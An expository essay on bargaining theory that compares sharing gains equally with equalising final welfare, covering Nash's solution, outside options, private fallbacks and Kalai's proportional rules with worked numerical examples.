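# Voluntary participation as an argument for equal gains over equal levels

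## Two rules for sharing and the argument from voluntary participation

When people, firms or states can achieve more together than apart, they have to agree on how to share what they achieve. Equality seems a natural guide, but it can mean either that all parties gain the same amount over what they would have had without the agreement, or that they all end at the same level of welfare. The choice between these rules hardly matters if the parties start from similar positions, but it matters a lot if one would do well alone and another badly.

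The argument from voluntary participation favours equal improvements over equal final levels. A party that would do well alone can refuse an agreement that makes it worse off, which equalising final levels can do but equal improvements cannot. On this argument, an arrangement that depends on everyone's consent should therefore share gains equally and leave final levels unequal. The argument is about which arrangements will last and assumes nothing about what anyone deserves.

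### The bargaining problem

The standard model comes from *The Bargaining Problem* by the mathematician John Nash (1950). Nash considered two individuals who can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way", where neither can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. He gave the absence of any cooperation the value zero for both individuals and measured all other prospects relative to it.

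Later theorists usually state that starting point separately. *Gradual Negotiations and Proportional Solutions* (Rachmilevitch, 2012) defines a bargaining problem as a pair $(S, d)$. The feasible set $S$ contains every combination of welfare levels that the parties can reach by cooperating. The disagreement point $d$ lists each party's fallback payoff $d_i$, which is what that party gets if cooperation fails (and may differ from what it has now). At least one outcome in $S$ must be better for everyone than $d$, since otherwise there is nothing to bargain over.

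The calculation is simplest when the parties can pay each other and value money alike. In *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, van Damme and Lang (2022) define each party's welfare as the value it places on the chosen outcome plus the money it holds. If one party hands over a unit of money, its welfare falls by one and the other's rises by one. Economists call this transferable utility. As long as nobody runs out of money, the parties can choose the outcome with the largest total welfare $V$ and use payments to divide it. The surplus is $V$ minus the sum of the fallback payoffs, which is the part of the total that exists only because of the agreement.

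Suppose two parties can produce 100 together. Without an agreement, the first would get 60 and the second 10, so the surplus is 30.

### Equal gains and equal levels

The equal-gains rule selects the best feasible outcome at which all parties gain the same amount over their fallback payoffs:

$$(d_1 + \varepsilon,\; d_2 + \varepsilon,\; \dots,\; d_n + \varepsilon), \quad \text{with } \varepsilon \text{ as large as } S \text{ allows.}$$

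The equal-levels rule selects the best feasible outcome at which all parties end at the same welfare:

$$(\lambda,\; \lambda,\; \dots,\; \lambda), \quad \text{with } \lambda \text{ as large as } S \text{ allows.}$$

On a graph with one party's welfare on each axis, each rule selects the point where a 45-degree line reaches the outer edge of the feasible set. The line starts at the disagreement point under equal gains and at the origin under equal levels, so the disagreement point does not affect the outcome under equal levels.

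With transferable utility the formulas become

$$\text{equal gains: } \; d_i + \frac{1}{n}\Big(V - \sum_j d_j\Big) \qquad\qquad \text{equal levels: } \; \frac{V}{n}$$

In the example, equal gains gives each party 15 of the surplus of 30, so they end at 75 and 25. Equal levels gives each party 50, so compared with their fallbacks, the first loses 10 and the second gains 40. Equal gains preserves the 50-unit gap between their fallbacks, while equal levels eliminates it.

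Bargaining theorists use the name "egalitarian solution" for the rule that equalises gains, not the one that equalises final welfare. They credit it to Kalai (1977), whose *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations* characterised the wider family of rules in which the parties' gains stand in a fixed ratio. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026), a paper on fairness in machine learning, distinguishes the egalitarian solution from a "Rawlsian" one that maximises the lowest utility. Where the parties can transfer welfare freely, the Rawlsian rule is equivalent to equal levels, because a transfer can raise the lowest utility as long as one party is worse off than another.

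In the theory of cooperative games, the two rules are called "equal division" and the "CIS-value" (or "equal surplus division"), and a single formula covers both. van den Brink, Chun and colleagues (2016), in *Consistency, population solidarity, and egalitarian solutions for TU-games*, let each party first take a fraction $\alpha$ of its fallback payoff, after which all share the remainder equally. Setting $\alpha = 0$ yields equal levels and $\alpha = 1$ yields equal gains, so the dispute between the rules is about how much of its fallback each party may take before the sharing starts. With $\alpha$ at one fifth, the parties in the example would first take 12 and 2, then split the remaining 86 equally, and end at 55 and 45. Shan and Kang (2026), in *Three characterizations of the weighted center of imputations value*, allow a different fraction for each party and, when the parties are sharing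 a surplus, interpret it as that party's degree of selfishness.

Both rules compare one party's welfare with another's, so both assume a common scale, which not every bargaining theorist accepts. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, describes one camp that treats the utilities in a bargaining problem as numbers without any concrete meaning, and another that treats them as something like willingness to pay. The equal-gains rule belongs to the second camp. Nash's own solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains, does not need a common scale, but it agrees with equal gains when money provides one. Nash noted that with a common medium of exchange each bargainer gets the same money profit. In the example, the product is largest when each party gains 15.

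Equalising gains requires only a way to compare the size of one party's gain with the size of the other's. Equalising levels also requires a common zero, so that one can tell when the two parties are equally well off. Suppose someone decides that the first party's welfare is really 1,000 units higher than the figures above in every outcome, including its fallback. Equal gains still adds 15 to each party. Equal levels now puts both at 550, so the first party, with a fallback of 1,060, loses 510 instead of 10. The participation condition, which requires that no party end below its fallback payoff, needs no common scale because each party compares the outcome only with its own fallback.

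### When equal levels leaves a party worse off

With transferable utility, equal levels gives each party $V/n$, an equal share of the total. The rule therefore breaks the participation condition if and only if some party's fallback $d_i$ exceeds $V/n$. Otherwise, even the better-placed party does at least as well as its fallback. The table keeps the total at 100 and varies the fallbacks.

| Fallbacks | Surplus | Equal gains | Equal levels | Effect of equal levels on the first party |
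|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 and 10 | 30 | 75 and 25 | 50 and 50 | loses 10 |
| 50 and 10 | 40 | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 | neither gains nor loses |
| 40 and 10 | 50 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 | gains 10 |
| 35 and 35 | 30 | 50 and 50 | 50 and 50 | gains 15 |

The two rules give the same result in the last row, as they do whenever all fallbacks are equal. Their results differ by 15 units in the third row, but both parties prefer either outcome to no agreement, so the participation condition gives no reason to reject equal levels in that case.

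Equivalently, for two parties, equal levels fails when the gap between their fallbacks is larger than the surplus. This happens in the first row, where the gap is 50 and the surplus is 30, but not in the third, where the gap is 30 and the surplus is 50. Unequal fallbacks are therefore not enough to make equal levels fail. The surplus must also be too small to raise the worse-placed party to the other's fallback. If the parties with fallbacks of 60 and 10 could produce 120 together, equal levels would give the first party only its fallback of 60. With any total above 120, both would gain.

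The same test works for larger groups. Babaioff and Feige (2019), in *A New Approach to Fair Distribution of Welfare*, describe three students who rent a flat and must divide the rooms. They could draw lots for the order of choosing. With the example's free parameter set at 0.1, the lottery is worth 0.5 units of money to each of the first two students and 0.6 to the third, for a total of 1.6. A better assignment of rooms raises the total to 1.7, which the students can share by paying one another. Equal levels would give each student about 0.57, so the third would do better to insist on the lottery. Equal gains would give each student about 0.03 more than the lottery.

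Babaioff and Feige themselves criticize a different fairness rule, the "envy-free" one, which sets payments so that no student would prefer another's room and payment to their own. The envy-free payments they calculate lower the first two students to about 0.43 and raise the third to 0.83. So the envy-free rule, like levelling, can produce a larger total and still leave some people worse off than before.

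Levelling can make a party worse off only if the agreement also redistributes what that party already has. Suppose the two parties in the main example are firms. If they merge, all earnings pass through one company, and the first firm's owners can end up with 50 when they would have had 60. If they keep their separate businesses and share only the 30 that a joint project brings in, no division of that 30 can take the first firm below 60. Levelling can then at most give all 30 to the second firm, for a result of 60 and 40. This is the constrained equal-levels rule, which Calleja, Llerena and Sudhölter (2019) analyse in *Welfare egalitarianism in surplus-sharing problems and convex games* and which a later section covers.

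Whether separate and joint benefits can be distinguished in this way varies from case to case. *New results on egalitarian values for games with a priori unions* (2024) recommends equal surplus division as a reasonable alternative to equal division where the two kinds of benefit are "neatly separable". Van den Brink and colleagues add that, depending on the application, players may have a right to all of what they could earn alone or to only part of it, and they read the participation condition as expressing the full claim. The argument from voluntary participation requires only that the first party can keep its 60 by saying no, whether or not it has a right to the full amount.

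### The argument in four steps

The economists Dutta and Ray come close to stating the argument from voluntary participation when they discuss what an egalitarian society can demand of its members. They write that any rule for allocating welfare must satisfy certain restrictions if the society as a whole is to remain viable. The rule they mention here is an extreme one, which divides the society's total equally regardless of what each member or group could produce.

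1. The arrangement takes effect, and stays in effect, only if every party consents to it.
2. A party consents only if it does not end below its fallback payoff.
3. The equal-gains rule never takes a party below its fallback payoff. The equal-levels rule sometimes does.
4. Therefore only the equal-gains rule is stable.

Premise 1 is true of some situations and false of others. A legislature, for example, can tax a minority without that minority's consent. In van Damme and Lang's model, the premise holds by construction because each player can force disagreement alone, so only mechanisms that give every player at least its fallback in expectation can operate. The word "stays" in the premise requires more than signing an agreement, and the section on agreements that nobody enforces examines this requirement. Two further sections examine whether the premise holds in practice, one for machine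 learning projects whose contributors can leave and the other for the choice of values for an AI system that powerful parties must accept.

Premise 2 is a claim about motives. It assumes that a party judges an agreement against its fallback payoff rather than some other benchmark, an assumption discussed in the next section, and that no party would accept a loss for the sake of fairness. To show that equal gains will win consent, the argument must also assume that a party will agree as long as it doesn't lose, which goes beyond the premise. The section on bargaining experiments compares these assumptions with what people do when real money is at stake.

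Premise 3 can be proved mathematically. For the first half, the disagreement point is itself feasible, so the largest feasible $\varepsilon$ cannot be negative, and no party ends below $d_i$. The example proves the second half. Van den Brink and colleagues add that among the mixtures of the two rules described above, only the pure equal-gains rule satisfies the participation condition in every case where the total covers the fallbacks. If the total is 70 and the fallbacks are 60 and 10, for example, there is no surplus, so any pooling of fallbacks leaves the first party with less than 60. The proof treats the fallbacks as fixed numbers. A later section covers parties whose fallback positions change before or after they agree.

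The step from premise 3 to the conclusion needs more support than the word "therefore" suggests. Premise 3 compares only two rules, but the conclusion is about all of them. Premise 3 also compares those rules over every possible set of fallbacks, while a party deciding whether to sign faces only one set. One section tests this step by considering whether the participation condition singles out equal gains from every other way of sharing, and another by considering equal levels with a guaranteed minimum for each party.

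Someone could accept all four steps and still object that the first party gets 75 only because it can walk away. Nothing in the argument answers this objection, because the argument is not about fairness, but people who use it often want to conclude that equal gains is also the right way to share. Whether the power to refuse can justify a larger share is a question for political philosophy, and it too has its own section.

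## What a party compares an agreement with

A party deciding whether to accept an agreement compares it with what would happen if it refused, which can be better or worse than its current situation. A promise that nobody will end up worse off than they are now is easy to explain and often easy to check, but it may not secure consent for this reason.

### The status quo, failed talks, outside options and threats

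Suppose a worker's current job is worth 40 and the employer offers new terms worth 45. The new terms are better than the current job, but if another firm offers 55, the worker will leave unless the employer matches it. *On the role of outside options in wage renegotiation* models a worker who reopens wage talks after receiving a better offer like this. If both sides are patient, the new wage can lie anywhere between the outside offer and the entire net surplus, and sometimes the worker leaves anyway.

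In an arms race, the outcome without an agreement can be worse than the status quo. Suppose two rival states each have 50 today, and each expects that if talks fail, both will build a costly new weapon and end up with 30. A treaty with inspections would leave each with 45. Each state would lose 5 compared with today but should still sign, because without the treaty it would lose 20. Requiring that each state keep at least its current 50 would rule the treaty out, since a total of 90 cannot give both states 50.

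The status quo is the right baseline when it would simply continue without an agreement. In *Social Contract II*, the game theorist Ken Binmore (1988) describes a firm that management and workers run inefficiently while they bargain over how to share the gains from running it better. Closing the firm would be far worse for both. Suppose management now gets 40 and the workers 30, closure would leave them with 5 and 20, and a well-run firm would produce 100. Equal gains over the present payoffs give management 55 and the workers 45. Equal gains over closure give them 42.5 and 57.5, so the baseline determines which side gets more. Binmore argues that closure is the wrong baseline unless one side can commit itself to it, because otherwise the firm carries on as before while the two sides argue.

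With such a commitment, a threat can replace the fallback. Return to the parties that can produce 100 together and would get 60 and 10 apart. Suppose the second party can sabotage the first, which would reduce the first party's payoff from 60 to 15 and its own from 10 to 5. If the first party believes the threat, the surplus is 80 and equal gains leads to 55 and 45. The first party consents to less than the 60 it would have had if the other had left it alone. (Whether such a baseline is just is a question for a later section.)

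Nash analysed threats of this kind in 1953. In his model each party first binds itself to what it will do if talks fail, and the resulting payoffs become the disagreement point. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, warn that the model's conclusions are meaningful only if the threats are real commitments. Otherwise the first party could ignore the threat, because the second party would have to give up 5 for nothing by carrying it out after talks had failed.

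The philosopher David Gauthier went further and dismissed such threats as idle because nobody carries them out. Binmore agrees that they need commitment but rejects Gauthier's reason. Rational bargainers who reach an agreement never carry out their threats, but what they agree on depends on what would have happened otherwise. Which threat is worth making also varies with circumstances. In the model of union bargaining in Cramton and Tracy's *Strikes and Holdouts*, the union chooses its threat, and strikes happen only when the real wage is low, because only then can the union expect a strike to win enough to cover its extra cost.

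### When an outside option changes the deal

Whether an outside option should be treated like any other fallback, with half the surplus added to it, depends on how talks can end. The standard way to study this is a model of alternating offers that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982.

Two parties take turns to propose a division of 100. Whoever rejects a proposal makes the next one, but a payoff that arrives one round later is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the same payoff now. Neither party gets anything while they talk. Let $x$ be what a party gets when it proposes. The other party could reject the proposal and get $x$ itself a round later, which is worth $\delta x$ now, so the proposer must offer $\delta x$ and can keep the rest:

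$$x = 100 - \delta x, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{100}{1+\delta}.$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ the proposer gets about 52.6. As the rounds become shorter, $\delta$ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears, and each party gets 50.

Suppose the first party can now leave for an outside option right after rejecting an offer. If the option is worth 40, the first party does better to keep bargaining, which can get it about 50. The second party knows this and has no reason to offer more, so the division stays at 50 and 50.

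If the option is worth 60, the first party will leave unless it gets at least that much, so the second party offers exactly 60 and keeps 40. The first party cannot push the offer up to 75 by threatening to leave, because it would lose by turning down 61 to collect 60. It gets slightly more, 64, when it makes the proposal, because the second party will accept $0.9 \times 40 = 36$, but this advantage also disappears as $\delta$ approaches 1.

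Under the outside option principle, an outside option changes the deal only if it is worth more than its holder would get without it, and the holder then gets exactly the option's value. The table compares this with giving each party the value of its option plus half the surplus, when two equally patient parties bargain in very short rounds.

| Outside options | Half the surplus added to each | Outside option principle |
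|---|---|---|
| 40 and 10 | 65 and 35 | 50 and 50 |
| 50 and 10 | 70 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
| 60 and 10 | 75 and 25 | 60 and 40 |
| 60 and 30 | 65 and 35 | 60 and 40 |

The middle column shows the equal-gains rule, with outside options as the fallbacks, and the right-hand column shows the constrained equal-levels rule. So in this model, parties who can walk away at any time and care only about their own payoffs end up as equal as their outside options allow. This is a difficulty for the argument from voluntary participation, in which the power to walk away is a reason for equal gains.

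Equal gains comes back if something other than a party's own choice can end the talks. Suppose delay costs nothing, but after every rejection there is a probability $\alpha$ that some outside event stops the negotiation and leaves the parties with $b_1$ and $b_2$. Osborne (2018), in *ECO2030*, a set of lecture slides, derives what the first party gets when it proposes. For a total of 100 it is

$$\frac{100 - b_2 + (1-\alpha)\,b_1}{2-\alpha} \;\longrightarrow\; b_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(100 - b_1 - b_2) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to 0.$$

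With breakdown payoffs of 60 and 10 and a breakdown risk of $\alpha = 0.1$ after each rejection, the party with 60 gets about 75.8 if it proposes first, and this falls to 75 as the risk becomes small. The parties therefore get 75 and 25 if a small risk of accident could impose the payoffs of 60 and 10, but 60 and 40 if those payoffs are options that a party may choose to take. A better breakdown payoff always helps its holder, because any rejection may leave the holder with it, whereas a better outside option doesn't help a party that would never use it.

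Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) compare the two motives for settling, impatience and the risk of breakdown, in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*. Both lead to Nash's solution as the motive becomes weak, provided that one chooses the right disagreement point for each. When impatience is the motive, the right point is what the parties get while the dispute continues, and an outside option only sets a minimum on what a party will accept. For example, if the first party received 20 during the dispute and the second nothing, equally patient parties would settle on 60 and 40, and an outside option of 40 would make no difference. The parties still gain equally, but relative to their payoffs during the dispute. This result also requires equal patience. With no payoffs during the dispute, a party that discounts delay at twice the other's rate gets only a third of the total.

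Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An Outside Option Experiment*, complain that economists have often "naively treated" outside options as disagreement payoffs. Their experiment, which a later section covers, favours the outside option principle. Hall and Milgrom (2007), in *The Limited Influence of Unemployment on the Wage Bargain*, apply similar reasoning to hiring. Once an employer and a job-seeker have found that they can both profit from a match, neither can credibly threaten to resume the search, only to delay agreement. The wage therefore depends on what delay costs each side, and unemployment elsewhere may have little effect on it.

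The principle depends on the rules of negotiation. In the model above, a party must hear an offer before it can leave. If it can instead leave as soon as the other side rejects its proposal, it can present that proposal as final. There are then several equilibria, and the other side believes the ultimatum in some but not in others. *Randomly Available Outside Options in Bargaining* finds a continuum of possible outcomes, some with delay, when options of intermediate value are available only at random times. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein present an example by Avner Shaked in which three parties must all agree and any division can be an equilibrium if none of them is too impatient.

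An outside option may also be a bargain with someone else. Abreu and Manea (2025), in *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle*, study a seller who can deal with either of two buyers. If the buyers value the good at 100 and 60, the outside option principle predicts a price of 60, because the second buyer's value is more than half of the first's. But when players' behaviour can depend on how earlier talks went, patient players can end up at any price from 50 to 100.

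The price can fall below 60 if everyone expects the seller to return to the same buyer after a failed round, because the buyers then hardly compete. It can rise towards 100 if the high-value buyer fears that a refusal will lead the seller into long and fruitless talks with the rival. Abreu and Manea recover the principle by ruling out extreme versions of both patterns. The low prices don't violate the participation condition, because the seller doesn't have an offer of 60 just because the rival values the good at 60.

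### Consent before, during and after uncertainty

Now suppose the parties decide before a coin toss determines which of them has a fallback of 60 and which has 10. Each has an expected fallback of 35. Equal levels gives each party 50 for certain, and equal gains gives each either 75 or 25, which averages 50. Both rules pass the participation condition before the toss, by the same margin. After the toss, the party with 60 rejects equal levels. The argument against equal levels therefore works only if the parties can still refuse once they know which of them has the higher fallback.

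Economists call consent before the toss *ex ante* and consent after everything is known *ex post*. The *interim* stage falls between them, when a party knows its own fallback but not the other's. For example, a party that knows its fallback is 50 will sign an agreement that gives it 80 or 30 with equal probability, depending on the other side's circumstances, because it expects 55 on average. If the result is 30 and it is still free to leave, it will take its fallback instead.

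An agreement that satisfies every party ex post also satisfies them at the earlier stages, but the reverse need not hold. The longer the parties can withdraw, the more agreements the participation condition excludes. Van Damme and Lang apply the condition at the interim stage because in their model each party already knows its own fallback when bargaining starts. A later section discusses the further problems that arise when fallbacks change over time.

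### Fallbacks that only their holders know

Under the equal-gains rule, each unit a party adds to its stated fallback raises its payoff by half a unit. If the first party claims 70 instead of 60, the surplus appears to be 20 and the party gets 80 instead of 75. The second party has the same incentive. If their claims add up to more than 100, there seems to be nothing to share, and they lose the real surplus of 30.

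Van Damme and Lang examine whether a better procedure could elicit the truth from two parties who know what every possible agreement is worth to both of them. Each party's fallback is private, but both know that some agreement is always better for both than none. The parties report their fallbacks, and the procedure selects an outcome, possibly by lottery. The main theorem assumes that the best achievable outcomes lie on a straight line, as they do when money can be transferred freely between the parties, and that every combination of possible fallbacks has some chance of occurring. It shows that if a procedure always reaches an efficient agreement, a party's expected payoff does not depend on its fallback.

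When the two fallbacks are statistically independent and agreement is certain, a party's true fallback never comes into play, so only the fallback it reports matters. If one report brought a better result than another, every party would make that report, whatever its true fallback.

The theorem is more surprising when the fallbacks are correlated. A party cannot win a concession by claiming a good fallback, even when the claim is easier to believe because one party tends to have a good fallback exactly when the other has a bad one. With a fixed total to divide, reporting is a game in which one party's gain is the other's loss. Each party can guarantee itself the value of that game whatever its fallback, so neither can expect more.

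Equal gains, by contrast, requires that a party with a better fallback end up with more. Take a party whose fallback is either 50 or 60, independently of the other party's. To gain equally in both cases, it must expect 10 more when its fallback is 60. But when its fallback is 50, it could claim 60. The only deterrent is the chance that this claim leads to disagreement, which would leave it with 50 rather than 60. If that chance is $q$, lying gains the party 10 and loses it $10q$ in expectation, so it does better by lying unless $q = 1$, when a claim of 60 always ends in disagreement.

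Van Damme and Lang prove the general result that, under the assumptions of their theorem, no procedure is both efficient and equal-gains. If the fallbacks are also independent, an equal-gains procedure ends in disagreement except possibly when both parties have their lowest fallback. If the parties also have no money to transfer, neither gains anything.

One of their examples shows how much the parties can lose this way. On a scale where the best agreements are worth 100 in total, each party's fallback is 10 or 40 with equal probability. The parties reach an agreement worth 30 to each only if both report 10. If the reports differ, there is no agreement, but the party that reported 10 gives 10 to the other. Every party then expects to gain exactly 5, whatever its fallback. A fixed 50-50 split would give a gain of 10 to a party with a fallback of 40, and a gain of 40 to a party with a fallback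 of 10. Both do better under equal levels than under equal gains, and neither has to reveal its fallback. More generally, van Damme and Lang show that in symmetric problems of this kind, any efficient and symmetric procedure amounts to an even split in expectation.

Van Damme and Lang argue that parties who can renegotiate won't tolerate waste, even if equal gains would justify some of it. Once a procedure has prescribed disagreement, the parties can see that both would profit from a deal, and since they foresee this, they may reject the procedure at the start. The handbook *Getting to Yes* advises people to improve their alternative to an agreement because it gives them power, but Van Damme and Lang add that improving it may change nothing if the other side cannot observe it.

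The impossibility does not apply if the parties can verify each other's fallbacks, as they might with a written job offer. When fallbacks are correlated, it can fail if there are three or more parties or if the best outcomes do not lie on a straight line. It also fails if the parties accept a small probability of disagreement, although van Damme and Lang think that even a small probability invites renegotiation, just as a large one does.

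A fixed division does not always solve the problem either. Suppose that without an agreement the first party would get 60 or 20 and the second would get 10 or 50, but never 60 and 50 together. An agreement worth 100 is then always better than none, yet no fixed division gives the first party at least 60 and the second at least 50. Van Damme and Lang prove that in such cases any procedure that assigns an efficient division to every pair of reported fallbacks must leave some party below its fallback. A procedure can avoid this only by ending the talks whenever the parties report 60 and 50, which cannot both be true, and both parties would then have a reason to start talking again.

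## Whether the participation condition singles out equal gains

Once the parties know their fallbacks, the participation condition rules out any outcome that someone would refuse. This usually leaves several outcomes that everyone could accept, and the parties still have to choose among them.

### The Meeting Game

In a game Binmore devised, Adam and Eve want to meet at one of ten places. They value the places differently and cannot pay each other. If they fail to meet, Adam gets 4 and Eve gets 2. Gains are measured from these fallback payoffs. The payoffs below come from Ślepowroński's *Fairness, Game Theory and Public Policy. The Case of Ken Binmore*, and Adam's figure always comes first.

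| Location | Payoffs | Gains | Product of gains | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 and 36 | −4 and 34 | – | 36 |
| 2 | 6 and 36 | 2 and 34 | 68 | 42 |
| 3 | 16 and 34 | 12 and 32 | 384 | 50 |
| 4 | 19 and 32 | 15 and 30 | 450 | 51 |
| 5 | 22 and 30 | 18 and 28 | 504 | 52 |
| 6 | 28 and 26 | 24 and 24 | 576 | 54 |
| 7 | 34 and 22 | 30 and 20 | 600 | 56 |
| 8 | 40 and 18 | 36 and 16 | 576 | 58 |
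| 9 | 44 and 8 | 40 and 6 | 240 | 52 |
| 10 | 46 and 0 | 42 and −2 | – | 46 |

Adam would refuse location 1 and Eve would refuse location 10. The other eight meet the participation condition. Requiring efficiency doesn't narrow the choice further, because a move from any of the eight to another makes either Adam or Eve worse off. Kalai (2007), in *Games in Coalitional Form*, calls outcomes that meet both requirements "imputations". He treats the requirements as uncontroversial and the choice among imputations as the problem a theory of bargaining has to solve.

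Equal gains selects location 6, where both gain 24. Location 6 also has the most equal final payoffs, so with these fallbacks the participation condition gives no reason to prefer equal gains to equal levels. Nash's solution selects location 7, where the product of the gains is largest, and a rule that maximises the total payoff selects location 8. Location 9 also satisfies the participation condition, although it gives Adam nearly all the benefit. If the two can draw lots and care only about expected payoffs, a one-in-four chance of location 9 and a three-in-four chance of location 10 gives Adam an expected payoff of 45.5 and Eve exactly her fallback of 2. A rule that gives one party as much as possible without leaving the other below their fallback therefore satisfies the participation condition too.

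If Adam's fallback rises to 30, he refuses location 6, which gives him 28, and only locations 7, 8 and 9 pass. The condition then excludes the location with the most equal payoffs, as the argument from voluntary participation predicts, but it does not single out equal gains. The gains are now 4 and 20 at location 7, 10 and 16 at location 8, and 14 and 6 at location 9. Location 8 comes closest to equal gains and has the largest product and total. Location 7 has the most equal final payoffs of the three, so the constrained equal-levels rule, which the next section covers, would choose it.

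### Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and the largest total

Write $g_i = u_i - d_i$ for a party's gain, where $u_i$ is its final payoff. Let $I_i$ be its ideal gain, the most it could gain at any outcome that passes the participation condition. Four rules for two parties then choose, among the outcomes that pass:

- equal gains: the best outcome with $g_1 = g_2$
- the Nash solution: the outcome with the largest $g_1 \times g_2$
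- the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution: the best outcome with $g_1/g_2 = I_1/I_2$
- the largest total: the outcome with the largest $u_1 + u_2$, a rule that Pivato (2009) discusses in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution*.

In the original Meeting Game with lotteries, Adam's ideal gain is 41.5 and Eve's is 34. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each about 65% of their ideal gain, 26.9 for Adam and 22.1 for Eve, through a nearly even lottery between locations 6 and 7. Rachmilevitch notes that parties may think some issues are too important to settle by gambling. *Nonconvex bargaining problems* (Xu and Yoshihara, 2020) surveys how theorists have extended the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions to problems where lotteries are unavailable.

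Nash derived his solution from five axioms, two of which are the participation condition and efficiency. Symmetry requires equal treatment of parties in identical positions, and scale invariance requires that the outcome not depend on the units used to measure each party's welfare. The fifth, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires that removing unchosen options leave the outcome unchanged.

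Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, replaced the last axiom with what is now called individual monotonicity, the requirement that a party should not lose when the feasible set expands in its favour. Nash's solution can violate this. Suppose either party can gain 100 while the other gains nothing, or both can gain 75, and lotteries over these outcomes are allowed. Nash's solution gives each party 75. Now add an outcome in which the first party gains 100 and the second gains 70. For any gain of the first party between 0 and 100, the second can now gain more than before, yet Nash's solution moves to the new outcome and the second party loses 5. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party about 76.9 in the expanded set.

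These differences disappear when the parties can transfer welfare one for one. In the earlier example with fallbacks of 60 and 10, Nash's solution and equal gains both give 75 and 25. Each party's ideal gain is the whole surplus of 30, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also divides it equally. The largest-total rule allows every division from 60 and 40 to 90 and 10, because they all have the same total.

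An argument for one of these rules can therefore look like an argument for another. The previous section's model, in which talks may break down by accident, led to 75 and 25 when the parties were dividing money, but in general it supports Nash's solution. Ślepowroński reports Binmore's view that rational players who bargain in the Meeting Game with full information end up at location 7, not the equal-gains location 6.

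The reason is the rate at which Adam and Eve can trade welfare. Between locations 3 and 8, Adam gains three units for every two that Eve gives up. Equal gains gives them 24 each regardless of this rate, but Nash's solution selects location 7 because Adam's gain rises by a quarter while Eve's falls by only a sixth. *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* proves formal versions of the claim that Nash's solution is a compromise between equal gains and the largest total, and that it leans towards the total. It also treats freely transferable welfare as the special case in which no welfare is lost in transfers.

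Formal models of negotiation can also support the egalitarian family. In *Bargaining under Liquidity Constraints*, Hu and Rocheteau (2020) study a buyer with a limited ability to pay who negotiates with a seller over several rounds. They use this model to provide foundations for both Nash's solution and Kalai's. Both solutions satisfy the participation condition, so neither result follows from that condition alone.

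### Monotonicity and Kalai's theorem

Suppose locations 7 to 10 are closed at first and open later. Eve's gain stays the same under equal gains but falls under the other three rules. Nash's solution first selects location 6, where she gains 24, and then location 7, where she gains 20. Her gain falls from 27.2 to 22.1 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution with lotteries, and from 24 to 16 under the largest-total rule.

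Kalai's monotonicity axiom rules out such losses. If $f$ is the rule and the feasible set grows from $S$ to $T$ while the fallbacks stay the same, then

$$f_i(S,d) \le f_i(T,d) \quad \text{for every party } i.$$

Together with symmetry and efficiency, this axiom leads to equal gains if a party can always take less than an agreement offers. In a simpler problem, Adam and Eve can each gain anything up to 24, whatever the other gets. Their positions are identical, so a symmetric rule gives both the same gain, and efficiency sets it at 24. Every outcome of this problem is also available in the Meeting Game, because the two can meet at location 6 and give up part of the benefit. By monotonicity, each must therefore gain at least 24 in the Meeting Game, and only location 6 satisfies this.

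Symmetry is essential here. Without it, monotonicity is compatible with any fixed ratio of gains. A rule that always gives Adam three units of gain for every two of Eve's selects location 7, and a ratio of nine to four selects location 8. This is why Kalai characterised the whole family of proportional rules in 1977. Carvalho (2021), in *Proportional Bargaining Solutions, Strictly Comprehensive Sets and the Axiom of Continuity*, states the theorem in a version sharpened by the economist Alvin Roth. It applies to convex feasible sets in which parties can discard welfare, with all fallbacks set to zero. A rule is proportional if and only if it satisfies five conditions:

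- Homogeneity: multiplying all possible gains by the same number multiplies the chosen gains by that number.
- Strong individual rationality: every party gains something.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives, as in Nash's theorem.
- Individual monotonicity: a party does not lose from an expansion that leaves unchanged what the others could get if that party gained nothing.
- Continuity: a small change in the feasible set does not make the outcome jump.

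Nash's solution fails the fourth condition and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails the third, so a rule that satisfies both must be of a different kind. Continuity matters less, because Carvalho proves that it follows from the other four conditions unless the feasible set has an edge along which one party can gain without the others losing.

The second condition is a stronger form of the participation condition, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions also satisfy it. In a related theorem, Rachmilevitch derives the proportional rules from the participation condition and three others. He also gives an example of a rule that violates only the participation condition. That rule takes the same amount from every party, as much as the feasible set allows. In this theorem, participation ensures that the parties share gains and not losses, but the fixed ratio comes from the other three conditions.

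The interim improvement condition applies when the parties don't yet know whether their options will expand. It requires that they can sign an interim agreement that is better for everyone than the fallbacks but does not affect the final outcome, whether or not the options expand. Of Rachmilevitch's four conditions, this is the only one that the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution fails.

Kalai's own axiom of step-by-step negotiation is similar in spirit. Rachmilevitch proves that neither condition implies the other in general, although step-by-step negotiation does imply interim improvement if the rule always gives every party a gain. Kalai's axiom covers any smaller problem that the parties solve first. It requires that they can treat the result as the new fallback and still reach the outcome they would have reached in a single negotiation:

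$$f(T,d) = f\big(T, f(S,d)\big).$$

Suppose Adam and Eve first settle on a temporary meeting place, the only one available that week, which is worth 24 to him and 7 to her. With these payoffs as the new fallbacks, Nash's solution selects location 8 instead of location 7. Eve ends with 18 instead of 22, so she has a reason to refuse the temporary place even though it is better for her than not meeting. Under equal gains, each would gain 5 from the temporary place, and the final choice would still be location 6.

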